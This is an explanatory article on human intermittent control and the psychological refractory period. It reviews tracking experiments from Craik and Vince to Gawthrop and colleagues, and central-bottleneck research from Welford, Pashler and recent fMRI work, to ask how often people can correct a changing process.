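# Intermittent control and the psychological refractory period as limits on how often people can correct a changing process

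## How human corrections are measured

Intermittent control is the hypothesis that people use what they see and feel to adjust their movements only at separate moments, even when the movement looks smooth. The psychological refractory period (PRP), an older finding, is the extra time people take to respond to a signal when it closely follows another. In the 1940s the psychologists Kenneth Craik and Margaret Vince connected the two and proposed that a person tracking a target makes two or three separate corrections a second.

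Researchers still dispute the connection between intermittent control and the psychological refractory period (PRP). Many psychologists explain the PRP as a queue, because the mental stage that chooses a response handles one task at a time. Some control engineers have built models that take in new information only when a prediction fails, and others have built models that switch control on and off. Other researchers argue that people correct continuously, and that delay and noise in the nervous system make their corrections look intermittent. The dispute bears on how fast people can correct a process that keeps changing, such as the path of a car in a gusty crosswind.

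### The feedback loop

Most of the tracking experiments use a version of the same task, in which a person uses a joystick to keep an on-screen dot on a target. In *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control*, van de Kamp, Gawthrop and colleagues (2013) used an oscilloscope 50 cm away as the screen and a second dot, 1 cm above the first, as the target. The distance between the dot and the target is the error. The person sees the error and moves the joystick, which changes the error they see next. This cycle is the feedback loop.

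Error can arise when the target moves or when a disturbance pushes the dot, as a gust pushes a car. Experimenters create disturbances by adding a hidden signal to the joystick signal. In pursuit tracking, the person sees both the target and the dot, while in compensatory tracking the screen shows only the error, so a moving target and a disturbance look the same.

The feedback delay is the total time that a person's eyes, nerves, brain and muscles take to respond to an error. In *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller*, Gaines (1969) reviewed models that an engineer named Hall had fitted to skilled pilots, all of which contained a delay of 200 milliseconds (ms). In *Visuo‐manual tracking*, Gollee, Gawthrop and colleagues (2017) estimated the delay at 111 ms for an easy joystick task and 189 ms for a harder one. Reaction time is closely related, but researchers measure it from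 a single signal to the start of the response.

The loop is closed while new information about the error can alter the hand's output, and open while it cannot. A ballistic movement, such as a throw, runs open loop from start to finish on a plan made beforehand. The hand can keep moving while the loop is open, because a plan may contain a long and elaborate movement. Intermittent control is hard to see because a loop that appears closed over ten seconds may contain open stretches of a few tenths of a second.

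### What the joystick controls

The difficulty of the task depends on how the joystick controls the dot. In a zero-order system, the joystick's position sets the dot's position. In a first-order system, it sets the dot's velocity, just as the opening of a bath tap sets how fast the water rises. In a second-order system, it sets the dot's acceleration. Pushing a heavy trolley with good wheels is similar, because the trolley keeps rolling after the push ends and needs a pull to stop it.

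If the target jumps 5 cm to the right and stays there, a person controlling a zero-order system moves the joystick once and leaves it. With a first-order system, the person must move the joystick out and then back to the centre, or the dot will overshoot the target. With a second-order system, the person must push the joystick, push it the opposite way to brake the dot, and then return it to the centre. Van de Kamp and colleagues point out that the person also needs more information to stabilise a second-order system, because it requires the dot's velocity as well as its position, while a first-order system requires only the position.

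Some second-order systems are also unstable, meaning that a small error grows if the person does nothing. The unstable system in the same experiment had a time constant of 0.92 seconds, about the same as a standing adult's. A small lean would grow nearly threefold in that time if the person didn't correct it.

### Delay and refractory interval

A feedback delay makes every correction late, but a person can still start a second correction before the first takes effect. A refractory interval, which is easily confused with a delay, is the time that must pass after one correction starts before new information can start another.

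Two target jumps in quick succession can distinguish a continuous controller from an intermittent one, even if both have a delay of 200 ms. A continuous controller would respond to everything it sees 200 ms later. An intermittent controller might take in an error as soon as it appears, but then have to wait 300 ms before taking in anything new. If the target jumped right and then back before the 300 ms had passed, both controllers would start responding to the first jump after 200 ms. The continuous controller would also respond to the second jump after 200 ms, but the intermittent one would take longer because it couldn't take in that jump until the wait ended.

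| Time between the two jumps | Second reaction time, continuous | Second reaction time, intermittent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 200 ms | 450 ms |
| 100 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |
| 200 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms |
| 300 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| 500 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |

The intermittent controller's reaction time to the second jump depends on the delay *d*, the open-loop interval *T* and the stimulus interval *s* (the time between the two jumps). When *s* is equal to *T* or longer, the reaction time is *d*. When *s* is shorter than *T*, it is *d* + (*T* − *s*), so shortening *s* by a millisecond lengthens the reaction time by a millisecond.

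If the target jumps every 100 ms, a continuous controller starts ten corrections a second, with two in transit at any moment. An intermittent controller that starts a correction every 300 ms makes only 3.3 a second, so some jumps never get their own correction. *Intermittent Control in Man and Machine* (Gawthrop, Gollee and Loram, 2014) reports a simulation of a similar case with a minimum interval of 500 ms. When the target moved away and came back within 200 ms or 100 ms, the simulated output stayed away for the full 500 ms, as if the target had done so.

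A controller acting on old information has to act gently, because a strong correction to an error that has since shrunk produces a new error in the opposite direction. Delay alone can therefore cause poor tracking of a fast-moving target, so poor tracking does not prove that there is a refractory interval.

### Fast movements and new corrections

People can make more than three movements a second. Salthouse (1985) tested 29 typists, with speeds from 18 to 113 words a minute, and found a median of 174 ms between keystrokes in ordinary copying, or nearly six keystrokes a second. If each keystroke were a separate response to a new event, this rate would rule out a refractory interval of 300 ms.

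Typists can type quickly because they prepare keystrokes in advance, but reacting to an unexpected event happens on a different timescale. When Salthouse limited how much upcoming text typists could see, they slowed noticeably once fewer than about four or five characters were visible. When the text vanished, they kept typing correctly for 13 characters on average. In an experiment by Logan, which Salthouse cites, typists told to stop as quickly as possible at a signal still typed about two and a half more characters.

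For a changing process, the rate that matters is how often a person makes new corrections to events they did not foresee. Counting movements does not measure this rate reliably. The count can be too high because one correction of a second-order system includes both a push and a counter-push. It can also be too low because muscles and limbs smooth the transitions between successive actions, so two corrections may appear as one continuous curve on the record. Researchers have therefore relied mainly on two less direct measurements.

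### The double step

The first method runs the test imagined above on real people. The target jumps, then jumps again after a short and variable interval, and the experimenter compares the two reaction times. The second jump must be unexpected, since a person who knows it is coming can prepare for it, as a typist does. Van de Kamp and colleagues varied both the timing and the direction of the jumps, so the second could reverse the first or continue in the same direction. The intervals between jumps ranged from 50 ms to 1 second with a zero-order system, and from 150 ms to 4 seconds with second-order systems, where people need longer to settle after a jump. The longest intervals provide the baseline, because the first response no longer interferes with the second.

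With a zero-order system, the start of each response stands out on the joystick record. With other systems, the hand moves throughout, and often no start is visible. *Identification of intermittent control in man and machine* (Loram, van de Kamp and colleagues, 2012) introduced a method for estimating delays without a visible start. The analyst fits one linear model that turns the target's jumps into the joystick signal, then shifts each jump separately in time until the model matches the signal as closely as possible. The shift is the estimated delay for that jump. If every jump needs the same shift, a continuous controller with a fixed delay can explain the record. If the second jump of a close pair needs a longer shift, a linear controller with a fixed delay cannot have produced the record. Van de Kamp and colleagues later used this method to report refractory delays in sustained tracking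 as well.

Such an experiment yields a refractory duration, the longest interval between stimuli at which the second response is still measurably late. This figure depends on which intervals were tested and how many people took part, because a small delay can go undetected in a small sample. In the zero-order task, with 13 participants and a second jump that reversed the first, van de Kamp and colleagues found late responses at intervals up to 250 ms. They also fitted a line to the late responses and extended it back to an interval of zero, which gave a maximum extra delay of 157 ms. If the second response strictly had to wait for the refractory period to end, as in the imagined controller, the two numbers would be equal. They treat the larger as an upper estimate of the refractory duration and the smaller as a lower one, so the 250 ms figure does not establish a limit of exactly four corrections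 a second.

The double step can also distinguish between two kinds of intermittent controller. Gawthrop and colleagues explain that if a controller samples at regular intervals, the first jump occurs at a random point in its cycle, so reaction times to both jumps vary. A controller triggered by error responds promptly to the first jump and delays only its response to the second.

The method doesn't show which stage of processing causes the delay. The second response might be late because the person was still perceiving the first jump, choosing a response to it, or carrying out that response. Sudden jumps are also unusual to track, and people may correct a slow drift differently.

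### The frequency analysis of continuous tracking

In the second measurement, the experimenter disturbs the dot continuously for a few minutes, without jumps, and calculates how much of the joystick signal a linear rule can reconstruct from the disturbance. A linear system responds to a sine wave with a sine wave of the same frequency, changed only in size and timing, and its response to many waves together is the sum of its responses to each.

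Gollee and colleagues asked 12 people to use a joystick to counter a disturbance made of 100 sine waves, spaced evenly from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second (Hz). The disturbance repeated every 10 seconds, but the participants could not predict it. At each of the 100 frequencies, an analyst can measure the size and lag of the hand's response, and from these estimate an average delay. The disturbance has no power between those frequencies, at 0.15 Hz for instance, so a linear controller's output would have none there either. Human joystick signals do have power there, which is part of the remnant, the part of the output that a linear response to the input does not explain. Some of the remnant also falls on the disturbed frequencies, where it is mixed with the linear response. It can be detected there when the same person responds differently to repeats of the same 10 seconds of disturbance.

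The remnant can be large. In this experiment, a linear model without noise accounted for 48% of joystick power with a first-order system, but only 8% when people controlled an unstable second-order system under instructions to wait as long as possible before intervening. Splitting joystick power into a linear part and a remnant measures how much a linear rule leaves out, but does not identify the cause. The remnant may come from noise in the senses or muscles, irregular sampling, errors too small to provoke a response, or a person changing methods partway through.

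A small remnant is not a reliable guide either. Gaines shows records of one operator following a slow sine wave, 10 seconds per cycle, through a system whose lag changed during the run. At a lag of about 0.25 seconds, the hand plainly moved in discrete steps, yet nearly all the record's energy was in the sine wave, and a linear model would have fitted well. At about 0.7 seconds, the steps had grown into large pulses, and a linear model would have fitted badly. The two stretches came within seconds of each other, and Gaines thought it plausible that the operator's strategy had not changed.

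Intermittent control is hard to distinguish from continuous control by average delay, because the average combines the response delay with the effect of the refractory interval. A disturbance that arrives at a random moment in a fixed open-loop interval waits, on average, for half that interval. When Gawthrop and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to one person's tracking, the continuous model needed a delay of 180 ms. The intermittent model needed a delay of 95 ms and an open-loop interval of 170 ms, and 95 plus half of 170 is also 180. The two models fitted equally well. Gollee, Mamma and colleagues found the same with volunteers balancing a virtual unstable load, and concluded that earlier successes of continuous models do not rule out intermittent control. In the one-person comparison, the two models' predictions diverged only above 2 to 3 Hz, which is also about where both stopped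 describing the person well.

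## Craik's case that people correct in discrete steps

Psychologists knew of a refractory pause in human responses before anyone applied the idea to tracking. In 1931 C. W. Telford published a paper on the "refractory phase" of voluntary and associative responses. He took the term from physiology, where it means the brief period after a nerve fibre fires when it cannot fire again. Telford found a similar effect when people responded to two signals in quick succession. According to Gaines, it appeared within an interval of about half a second. A nerve fibre recovers in a few thousandths of a second, so a pause this long had to come from a slower process between the signal and the response.

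Telford's signals were separate events with nothing to track between them, so his result could not show whether a gunner following a moving tank would pause in the same way. During the Second World War, Kenneth Craik linked Telford's finding to continuous tracking.

### Gunnery and the sampled servo

Craik had strong interests in both engineering and behaviour. According to MRC CBU's *Notes on the work of the Medical Research Council Applied Psychology Unit*, the council put him in charge of its new Cambridge unit early in 1944. The Cambridge group had been working on aircraft and armoured vehicles since 1939. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society names Craik, Margaret Vince and W. E. Hick as the members who studied how a system's design affects manual control. In 1944 Craik wrote an unpublished report on control mechanisms in tank gunnery. He died in a road accident the following year,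 and the *British Journal of Psychology* published his theory of the human operator in two parts, in 1947 and 1948.

A gunner who turns a handle to keep a sight on a moving target is part of a feedback loop, along with the handle, the drive and the gun. To predict how the loop will behave, an engineer needs to describe the gunner in the same terms as the machinery. Craik described the gunner as a "sampled servo-controller". *Evidence for an Error Deadzone in Compensatory Tracking* (Wolpert, Miall and colleagues, 1992) quotes the phrase from his 1947 paper. A servo measures the gap between where something is and where it should be, and drives that gap towards zero. An ordinary servo measures the gap continuously, while a sampled one measures it at separate moments and carries out a correction in between, without taking in anything new.

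Craik based this description on what tracking records looked like. He wrote of "intermittent corrections" made up of "ballistic movements", and he expected to see them even when the target moved smoothly. Gaines (1965), in *Discontinuities in Tracking Strategies*, explained that a linear servo following a smooth input produces a smooth output. If the hand moves in steps while the target moves smoothly, the steps must therefore arise in the person or in the control.

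Craik also discussed the advantages of sampled control, one of which appears when feedback is delayed. Suppose the sight is 10 mm off the target and any correction takes 200 ms to show. A controller that issues a full correction every 100 ms will issue one of 10 mm, measure the same error 100 ms later, and issue another 10 mm, so the sight will overshoot by 10 mm. A controller that issues one correction and waits for the result will bring the sight onto the target. But a continuous controller could also avoid the overshoot by keeping track of the corrections it had already issued and subtracting them from the error, so the usefulness of sampling does not prove that people sample.

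### From a late response to two or three a second

Vince's experiments, published in 1948, gave the theory its main support. Using the double step described earlier, she found that the closer together the jumps came, the longer people took to respond to the second one. Van de Kamp and colleagues report that her delays ranged from 200 to 500 ms. A continuous controller with a fixed delay would not produce this pattern.

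From these findings Craik and Vince concluded that people act as an intermittent servo, taking two to three actions a second. Their reasoning depends on a cycle in which a person sees an error, chooses a correction, carries it out as a single planned movement, and looks at the result before choosing again. Gaines later estimated the reaction time and the duration of a hand movement in simple tracking at about 180 ms each. If the movement follows the reaction time, a cycle lasts about 360 ms, which allows about 2.8 corrections a second, within Craik's range.

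The sum is valid only if the stages do not overlap. If a person could choose the next correction while the hand was still carrying out the last one, the cycle could shrink towards 180 ms and the rate could approach 5.6 corrections a second. A late response to the second of two jumps shows that something has to wait, but not that it has to wait until the hand stops.

Hick's 1948 paper on "the discontinuous functioning of the human operator in pursuit tasks" belongs to the same line of work. Gaines cites it with Craik's as part of the evidence that led engineers to build sampled-data models, most of which sampled information at fixed intervals. American engineering psychologists also took notice quickly. In *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, a review for the US Air Force, Fitts (1949) included a section on the psychological refractory phase and another on system equations for the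 human controller.

### Tustin's flat handle and his linear law

In 1947 the engineer Arnold Tustin published a record of an operator's handle position while aiming a gun turret, which seems to show Craik's steps directly. The trace is a series of plateaus with quick changes between them. Markkula, Boer and colleagues (2018) reproduce it in *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors* as an early observation of apparently intermittent control, and point out that the handle stays still for a large fraction of the time.

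A sampled servo would produce a plateau if it made a correction and then held the handle still until the next sample. But an operator might also hold the handle still because the error was too small to bother with, or because friction made tiny adjustments difficult. If the handle sets the speed of a gun turret, holding it in one place keeps the turret turning steadily, so an operator who had matched the target's speed would have no reason to move it.

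Although Tustin recorded the plateaus, his own model had no steps. He suggested that an "appropriate linear law" could account for most of what an operator does, despite some discontinuities and irregular fluctuations in the output. Gaines calls this the earliest study of the operator as a linear servo, and it began the tradition of treating people as approximately continuous controllers.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Any part of the hand's movement unrelated to the target acts as a disturbance, and if much of it reached the gun it would add to the aiming error. Gaines showed that when the operator aims well, little of this unrelated movement can be reaching the gun, because the error is small. Either the operator makes little of it or the heavy machine smooths it away. The gun's path then follows the target closely, and a linear rule will fit the relation between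 them however jerkily the handle moves.

In his 1965 talk, Gaines reported that the output of Hall's pilots correlated above 0.9 with that of Hall's linear models for some simulated aircraft, but below 0.5 for others. The poor fits came from aircraft that responded slowly and tended to oscillate. How linear a pilot seemed therefore depended heavily on the aircraft, and a good fit for an easy aircraft could not show whether the pilot was correcting in steps.

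### Errors too small to correct

Craik knew that a refractory period was not the only possible cause of steps. People might correct only when the error passes some threshold, and engineers call the range below it a dead zone. The hand would then rest while the error grew, move once it passed the threshold, and rest again, even without a refractory period.

Wolpert and colleagues set out Craik's two arguments against the idea that people pause because they ignore errors within a dead zone. First, people can see errors much smaller than those they let build up before moving, so the limits of eyesight cannot explain the pauses. Second, a dead zone would make the rate of corrections depend on how fast and how far the target moved, because a faster target would reach the edge of the zone sooner. Craik therefore preferred the refractory period as an explanation.

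Wolpert and colleagues tested for a dead zone 45 years later. Two men used wrist movements to keep a marker on a stationary target while a disturbance pushed it away. Whenever the true error fell inside a hidden zone around the target, the computer drew the marker exactly on the target. This made a man's tracking worse only when the hidden zone was bigger than the errors he would have ignored anyway, so the size at which his tracking began to worsen gave the size of his own dead zone. Both men had a dead zone, which extended between 1.3 and 3.3 mm on either side of the target, depending on the conditions.

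The results support Craik's premise about eyesight but not the conclusion he drew from it. One of the men ignored errors of up to 0.23 degrees of visual angle when he sat 50 cm from the screen, but began correcting at 0.07 degrees when he sat 2.5 metres away. His eyes could evidently detect errors about a third the size of those he ignored at close range. He still had a dead zone, a range of errors he left uncorrected, and the authors suggest that a cognitive process sets its width.

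Craik's argument about speed is also weaker because the dead zone grew with the speed of the target. When the disturbance ran three times as fast, one man's zone became 1.75 times as wide and the other's twice as wide. The error would therefore reach the edge of the zone in roughly 0.6 to 0.7 of the original time, rather than the third it would take if the width were fixed. The rate of corrections would still rise with target speed, but much less than Craik's argument assumes, and the rise would be harder to notice in a record. Two practised subjects are a small sample for estimating other people's dead zones, but they are enough to show that Craik ruled the idea out too quickly.

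None of this is evidence against a refractory period, because the method detects a dead zone whether or not the person is also refractory, and both could affect the same person's movements. Vince's double steps are better evidence for the refractory period than the tracking records are, because a large second jump immediately exceeds any plausible dead zone and people still respond to it late.

### Why skilled tracking looks smooth

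The obvious objection to Craik is that skilled people do not seem to move in steps. A good driver turns the wheel into a bend in one continuous movement, and many tracking records look similarly smooth.

Craik answered that prediction and practice make the movement smooth. A ballistic movement can have any shape the person is able to plan. When the target follows a familiar curve, the person can plan a third of a second of curved movement, then another piece that starts at the speed at which the last one ended. Because each plan turns out to be right, the joins don't show until the target moves unexpectedly and the next plan has to differ from the one before. Van de Kamp and colleagues add that the inertia of limbs and machines also smooths over the joins.

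Later observations agree with the part of Craik's account about prediction. Wolpert and colleagues note that people tracking a single sine wave soon become smooth, while a disturbance made of four unrelated sine waves produces the most obvious steps. Even with that disturbance, they saw responses range from clear steps to moments of almost smooth pursuit, and they knew of no good statistic for how much of a response consists of separate corrections. But a continuous controller would also look smoother with a predictable target, because it would have fewer errors to correct, so smooth tracking under easy conditions is consistent with both views.

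Accounts of Craik's view also differ on whether control stays intermittent with a predictable target, which affects how often people can make corrections. Van de Kamp and colleagues present him as holding that intermittent control remains the mechanism in sustained tracking and that prediction only hides it. In the summary by Wolpert and colleagues, practice with a predictable target can suppress the intermittent process or replace it with smooth pursuit. If the steps are only hidden, a skilled driver on a familiar road is still limited to two or three new corrections a second, and the limit will show as soon as something unforeseen happens. If smooth pursuit has replaced the steps, the limit may no longer apply to that driver.

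### Looking for the hidden steps

Taken loosely, Craik's reply fits any evidence, because steps in a record would confirm the theory and a smooth record would mean only that the steps were hidden. The reply is testable only if it predicts what would happen if an experimenter removed whatever was hiding them.

One way is to make a person wait longer to see what each correction has done. An experiment of this kind produced the sine-wave records described earlier, in which discrete movements grew into large pulses as the lag increased. Gaines argued that the lag had separated corrections that normally run together. He pointed out that in simple tracking a person's internal delay and movement time are about equal, so one correction blends into the next. The evidence is suggestive, but lag also makes a task harder, and people may start to move and wait because continuous correction has stopped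 working. The hand already moved in steps at the shorter lag of about 0.25 seconds, but that does not prove that it moves in steps when there is no lag.

The inertia of a heavy control lengthens corrections as well as smoothing them. Gaines had people steer with a heavy rolling ball instead of the usual light joystick. Their individual movements took much longer, and varied more in duration, than those another researcher had recorded with a light stick. Even the smallest movements took about 200 ms. The pace of movement on a heavy control such as a gun turret may therefore depend as much on the machinery as on the gunner.

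A more decisive test is to present a double step while people are already tracking. If their corrections are still discrete but hidden, the second response should be late, as it was for Vince's subjects. Nobody in the 1940s could do this properly, because the start of a new correction is hard to find in the record of a hand that is already moving. According to Gaines, recorders fast enough to capture such movements accurately became readily available only in the early 1950s, and computers to analyse the recordings only later that decade. Van de Kamp and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the question had been open for more than sixty years.

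Equipment was only part of the reason. According to the MRC CBU history, the unit increasingly saw people as monitors of complex machines and moved its attention from manual skill to perception and decisions. American engineers went on refining linear models of pilots. Gaines told a Cambridge audience in 1965 that British psychologists had turned to tasks such as pressing keys, in which every response is separate by design. These tasks made the refractory period far easier to measure and suited A. T. Welford's 1952 single-channel theory, in which a second signal has to wait while the person deals with the first.

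## The refractory period as a queue for choosing responses

Welford proposed that the wait occurs at the stage where a person chooses how to respond to a signal, an idea Craik had hinted at in 1947. Psychologists now call this stage a central bottleneck because it comes between perception and movement and handles only one task at a time. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, reviewed four decades of experiments on the idea, including his own from 1984.

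In a typical experiment, a person hears a high or low tone and presses one of two keys to show which it was. Then a letter appears, and the person names it aloud. When the letter comes soon after the tone, the spoken response is delayed, often by several hundred milliseconds, while the keypress hardly changes.

The second response is late even when people know when the second signal will come. Bertelson kept the interval between the signals constant through a whole block of trials in 1967 and still found the delay, and making the trials unpredictable increased it only slightly. Competition for the same muscles can't explain the delay either, because Pashler reports it when people respond with a hand and an eye, a hand and the voice, or the voice and a foot.

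### The arithmetic of the queue

Suppose that each task has three stages: perceiving the signal (A), choosing the response (B) and carrying it out (C). Two tasks can overlap at A and C, but only one at a time can be at B. Let S be the stimulus interval, and start a clock at the first signal. The first task leaves stage B at A1 + B1. The second signal arrives at S, and the person has perceived it by S + A2. The second choice can start only when both of these things have happened, so it starts at the later of the two times. Choosing and carrying out the second response then take a further B2 + C2. Reaction time runs from the second signal, so S has to come off the total:

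RT2 = max(A1 + B1, S + A2) + B2 + C2 − S

Suppose perception takes 100 ms, choice 150 ms and execution 100 ms in both tasks, so that either task alone takes 350 ms. If S is 50 ms, the person has perceived the second signal by 150 ms after the first signal appears, but the first task occupies the choice stage, B, until 250 ms. The second task therefore waits 100 ms, and its response comes at 250 + 150 + 100 = 500 ms, which is 450 ms after its own signal. If S is 200 ms, the first choice ends at 250 ms and the second perception at 300 ms, so the second task doesn't wait and its reaction time is 350 ms.

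At short intervals the first task alone determines when the second choice can start. The second response therefore comes 500 ms after the first signal, whether the second signal arrives at 50 ms or at 100 ms. Presenting the second signal 10 ms earlier doesn't make the response any earlier, so it adds 10 ms to the reaction time, and a graph of reaction time against interval has a slope of −1. Pashler notes that measured slopes are often close to this. In the example, the line slopes down until the interval reaches A1 + B1 − A2, or 150 ms, and is flat after that.

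The intermittent controller described earlier produces the same graph. Its reaction time at short intervals was *d* + (*T* − *s*), and the queue equation takes this form if *d* is the whole of the second task, A2 + B2 + C2, and *T* is A1 + B1 − A2. We therefore can't tell from the graph alone whether there is a queue or a controller that shuts out new information for a fixed time. The two differ in that a harder first choice lengthens the wait in a queue but doesn't change the controller's fixed time.

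### Adding work to one stage

Pashler explains how to test for the queue by imagining a bank with a single teller. A customer who fills in a deposit slip slowly while the teller is serving someone else loses no time. A customer who talks to the teller for three extra minutes spends three extra minutes in the bank, however long the queue was. In the worked example, 50 ms of extra work changes the second reaction time (in ms) as follows:

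| Stimulus interval | No extra work | Extra perception, task 2 | Extra choice, task 2 | Extra choice, task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 550 | 550 |
| 50 | 450 | 450 | 500 | 500 |
| 100 | 400 | 400 | 450 | 450 |
| 150 | 350 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 200 | 350 | 400 | 400 | 350 |

At an interval of 50 ms, the extra perception finishes during the 100 ms wait, so it doesn't delay the second response. The extra choice starts after the wait and delays the response by the full 50 ms. If only execution had to queue, extra choice in the second task would also finish during the wait and add no delay. If perception had to queue, extra perception would delay the response by its full duration.

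In Pashler's 1984 experiments and several later ones, dimming the second signal slowed responses to it less when it came soon after the first. Van Selst and Johnston, in *Dual-task Interference When a Response is Not Required*, distorted the second signal instead. Twenty people judged a tone and then pressed with the left or right foot to show whether a letter was an A or an H. Half the letters had tilted sides and a lowered crossbar. The distortion slowed people substantially when the letter came 1,142 ms after the tone, but hardly at all when it came 43 ms after.

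In a 1992 experiment, McCann and Johnston made the second choice harder. People pressed a key according to the size of a shape, with the sizes assigned to the keys either in order or shuffled. Shuffling added about 60 ms to the second reaction time, whether the interval between the tasks was short or long. In one of Pashler's comparisons, people named the highest digit in a display more than 100 ms faster than they pressed a button for it, and the interval had much the same effect on both responses.

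Work added to the first task should delay the second response only if that work comes before the first choice ends. Van Selst and Johnston made some tones harder to judge, which slowed the first response by 125 ms. The second response slowed too, but only at short intervals. When the first response is slow by chance, the second also tends to be slow, and this link is strongest at the shortest intervals.

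Pashler and Christian added work after the first choice by having participants answer the first signal with either one keypress or three. The three keypresses took 489 ms longer to finish than the one, but the spoken response to the second signal came only 64 ms later, so it was not waiting for the hand to stop. A strict queue for stage B would not produce even this short delay. Pashler suggests that people had to correct the keypress sequence on a few trials, which would have occupied stage B again.

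When both responses were limb movements, however, people who were partway through a sequence of keypresses almost always finished it before responding with the other hand or a foot. Craik's estimate of two or three corrections a second assumed that a person finishes one movement before choosing the next. The spoken responses show that people can choose a response before the previous movement ends, but a tracker makes every correction with the same hand, and using the same hand may itself cause a delay.

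### What counts as choosing

The second response can be late even when the first signal requires no response. In Van Selst and Johnston's experiment, people had to press a key if a tone was higher than a reference tone and do nothing if it was lower. The second reaction was slower at the shortest interval between the signals than at the longest, by 461 ms when the tone required a keypress and by 232 ms when it did not. Since there was no first movement to interfere, the 232 ms must come from an earlier stage, and deciding not to respond seems to be enough to occupy that stage. If tracking works the same way, a person who notices a small error and decides not to correct it would still be slow to respond to the next one.

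Other mental work appears to use the same stage. Pashler's examples include retrieving something from memory, mentally rotating a letter, and comparing two boxes of nearly equal width. Recognising a familiar letter does not seem to use this stage. Tracking could involve either kind of perception, since a large jump is obvious at a glance but a small gap between a dot and a target may need a careful comparison.

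Telford's original finding fits the account less well, because his participants' second responses were late even though they already knew which response to make. Pashler thinks that starting a prepared response may also require the bottleneck. Uncertainty about timing also matters more in such simple tasks. Davis found in 1959 that a first signal slowed the response to a second even when people did not have to respond to the first.

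Preparation also makes a refractory duration harder to measure. Second reaction times often keep falling gradually as the interval between stimuli grows beyond a second, long after the first choice must have ended. Pashler attributes this to people slowly preparing for the second task once they have finished the first. A refractory duration read from such a curve would overstate how long stage B was busy.

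None of these experiments shows that the queue is unavoidable. Some psychologists think that people can choose responses for two tasks at the same time, or that they choose one at a time as a strategy. Both ideas are relevant to whether practice could remove the delay.

### Brain recordings

A reaction time includes every stage, so the argument for stage B has to infer the delayed stage from which kinds of extra work no longer lengthen the reaction time. Recordings of brain activity can time some of the stages separately. In 1998 the psychologist Steven Luck measured the P3 wave, a change in voltage at the scalp that is larger after an unlikely signal than after a likely one. This difference can't appear until the person has identified the signal, so Luck used its timing to mark the end of perception.

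Twelve people saw a red or green box followed by an X or an O, and pressed a button for each. One letter was three times as common as the other. When the letter appeared 50 ms after the box instead of 350 ms, people responded to it about 220 ms more slowly, but the P3, a brain response to the letter, was only 51 ms later. Most of the delay therefore seemed to arise after people had identified the letter.

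The P3 might have moved so little because its timing is insensitive. Luck tested this by dimming the letter for 12 new participants. Dimming delayed the P3 by a similar amount, about 60 ms, at every interval, but it slowed reactions less at short intervals. The worked example predicts this result, because dimming always makes perception take longer, but at short intervals the extra time overlaps with the wait.

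The evidence about the P3 is conflicting. *The Brain's Router*, which models the bottleneck as a network of neurons, cites an experiment by its own authors in which a late wave resembling the P3 shifted by about as much as the response did. They regard the wave as a sign of the central stage. If they are right, Luck's P3 does not mark the end of perception, and its small shift needs another explanation. But Luck also measured an earlier wave, the P2, which differed between the rare and common letters. Its timing did not change significantly with the interval, so people could evidently begin to tell the letters apart without waiting, whatever the P3 represents.

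Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is better at locating activity, but it measures a change in blood oxygen that peaks seconds after the event. Dux and colleagues used it in 2006 to compare intervals of 300 ms and 1,560 ms. *Dissociated modulations of multivoxel activation patterns* explains that they looked for areas where the timing of activity followed the delay in the second task. They found such areas in the frontal lobes, though *The Brain's Router* describes the shift in peak activity there as slight. A longer response in an area that serves both tasks is also ambiguous, because the second task might have waited for the first or both might have run slowly at the same time.

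In *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, Yue, Newton and Marois (2025) had 26 people move their eyes to one of eight places according to a sound, and press one of eight keys according to a colour. They scanned the participants' brains every 199 ms. Using scans of people doing one task alone, they trained a computer program to recognise the pattern of activity for each sound and colour. They then used the program to follow each task separately when the two overlapped.

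The second response was 535 ms slower at an interval of 300 ms than at 1,500 ms. At the short interval, the second task's pattern in a network of frontal and parietal areas peaked 697 ms later than when people did that task alone, while the first task's pattern kept its normal timing. The second pattern also tended to start later in people whose responses were delayed more. In the auditory cortex, the pattern for a sound that came second was not measurably delayed.

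This is stronger evidence for a queue than a longer response in a shared area. It is less informative about vision, which tracking usually depends on, because eye movements made the recordings from the visual cortex too hard to interpret. The three stages also don't correspond neatly to three sets of brain areas. When people did one task alone, activity in the motor areas peaked at about the same time as in the frontal and parietal network, although execution should come after choice. Yue and colleagues conclude that motor areas take part in choosing the response.

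### From two tasks to one moving target

In most of these experiments, the two signals are unrelated, and people must make a separate response to each by following an arbitrary rule. A person tracking a target, by contrast, corrects one error with one hand, and the rule is easy to follow: move the dot towards the target.

Stage B should be shorter when the rule for choosing a response is easy. Yue's participants took about a second to respond to one of eight sounds or colours, even when they did one task alone. Pushing a joystick towards a target involves much less choosing. If stage B took only 30 ms in the worked example, the second response would be late only at intervals below 30 ms, and few experiments would detect the delay. Stage B might take longer with a second-order system, because the person has to decide on both a push and a counter-push.

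The bottleneck account therefore doesn't predict any particular correction rate. If stage B takes 150 ms and everything else can overlap with it, a person could choose 6.7 responses a second, more than twice Craik's figure. The rate would fall to his figure only if choices took longer or also had to wait for the hand.

The queue remains even when people have only one task. In another of Pashler's experiments, people pressed keys in response to runs of ten letters, using the same rule throughout. Sometimes they could see the next letter before responding to the current one. They responded faster with this preview, and making the letters harder to perceive no longer slowed them. Making the responses harder to choose slowed them equally with or without preview, which suggests that they were still choosing one response at a time.

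Pashler and Johnston also tested whether repetition could make a task automatic. A task that people had just performed repeatedly still delayed a second task at least as much as one they performed once. Both experiments resemble tracking more closely than a single pair of signals does, but each letter or tone was still a separate event with its own response.

In tracking, a new error can make the previous correction unnecessary. Logan and Burkell studied a similar case in 1986. People pressed a key in response to a letter, but on some trials a tone meant they should withhold that response and press a key with the other hand. When the tone came soon after the letter, the second response was late if they failed to stop the first, but hardly delayed if they succeeded. Pashler suggests that when they succeeded, the tone had interrupted the choice of the first response, so the choice of the second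 did not have to wait for it to finish.

A person who sees a target jump to the right and immediately back might likewise abandon the first correction and begin the second at once. This can't always happen, because people responded late to reversals at intervals of up to 250 ms in the zero-order double steps described earlier. But if it sometimes happens, a delay measured when people must make both responses may not apply when they are free to drop one.

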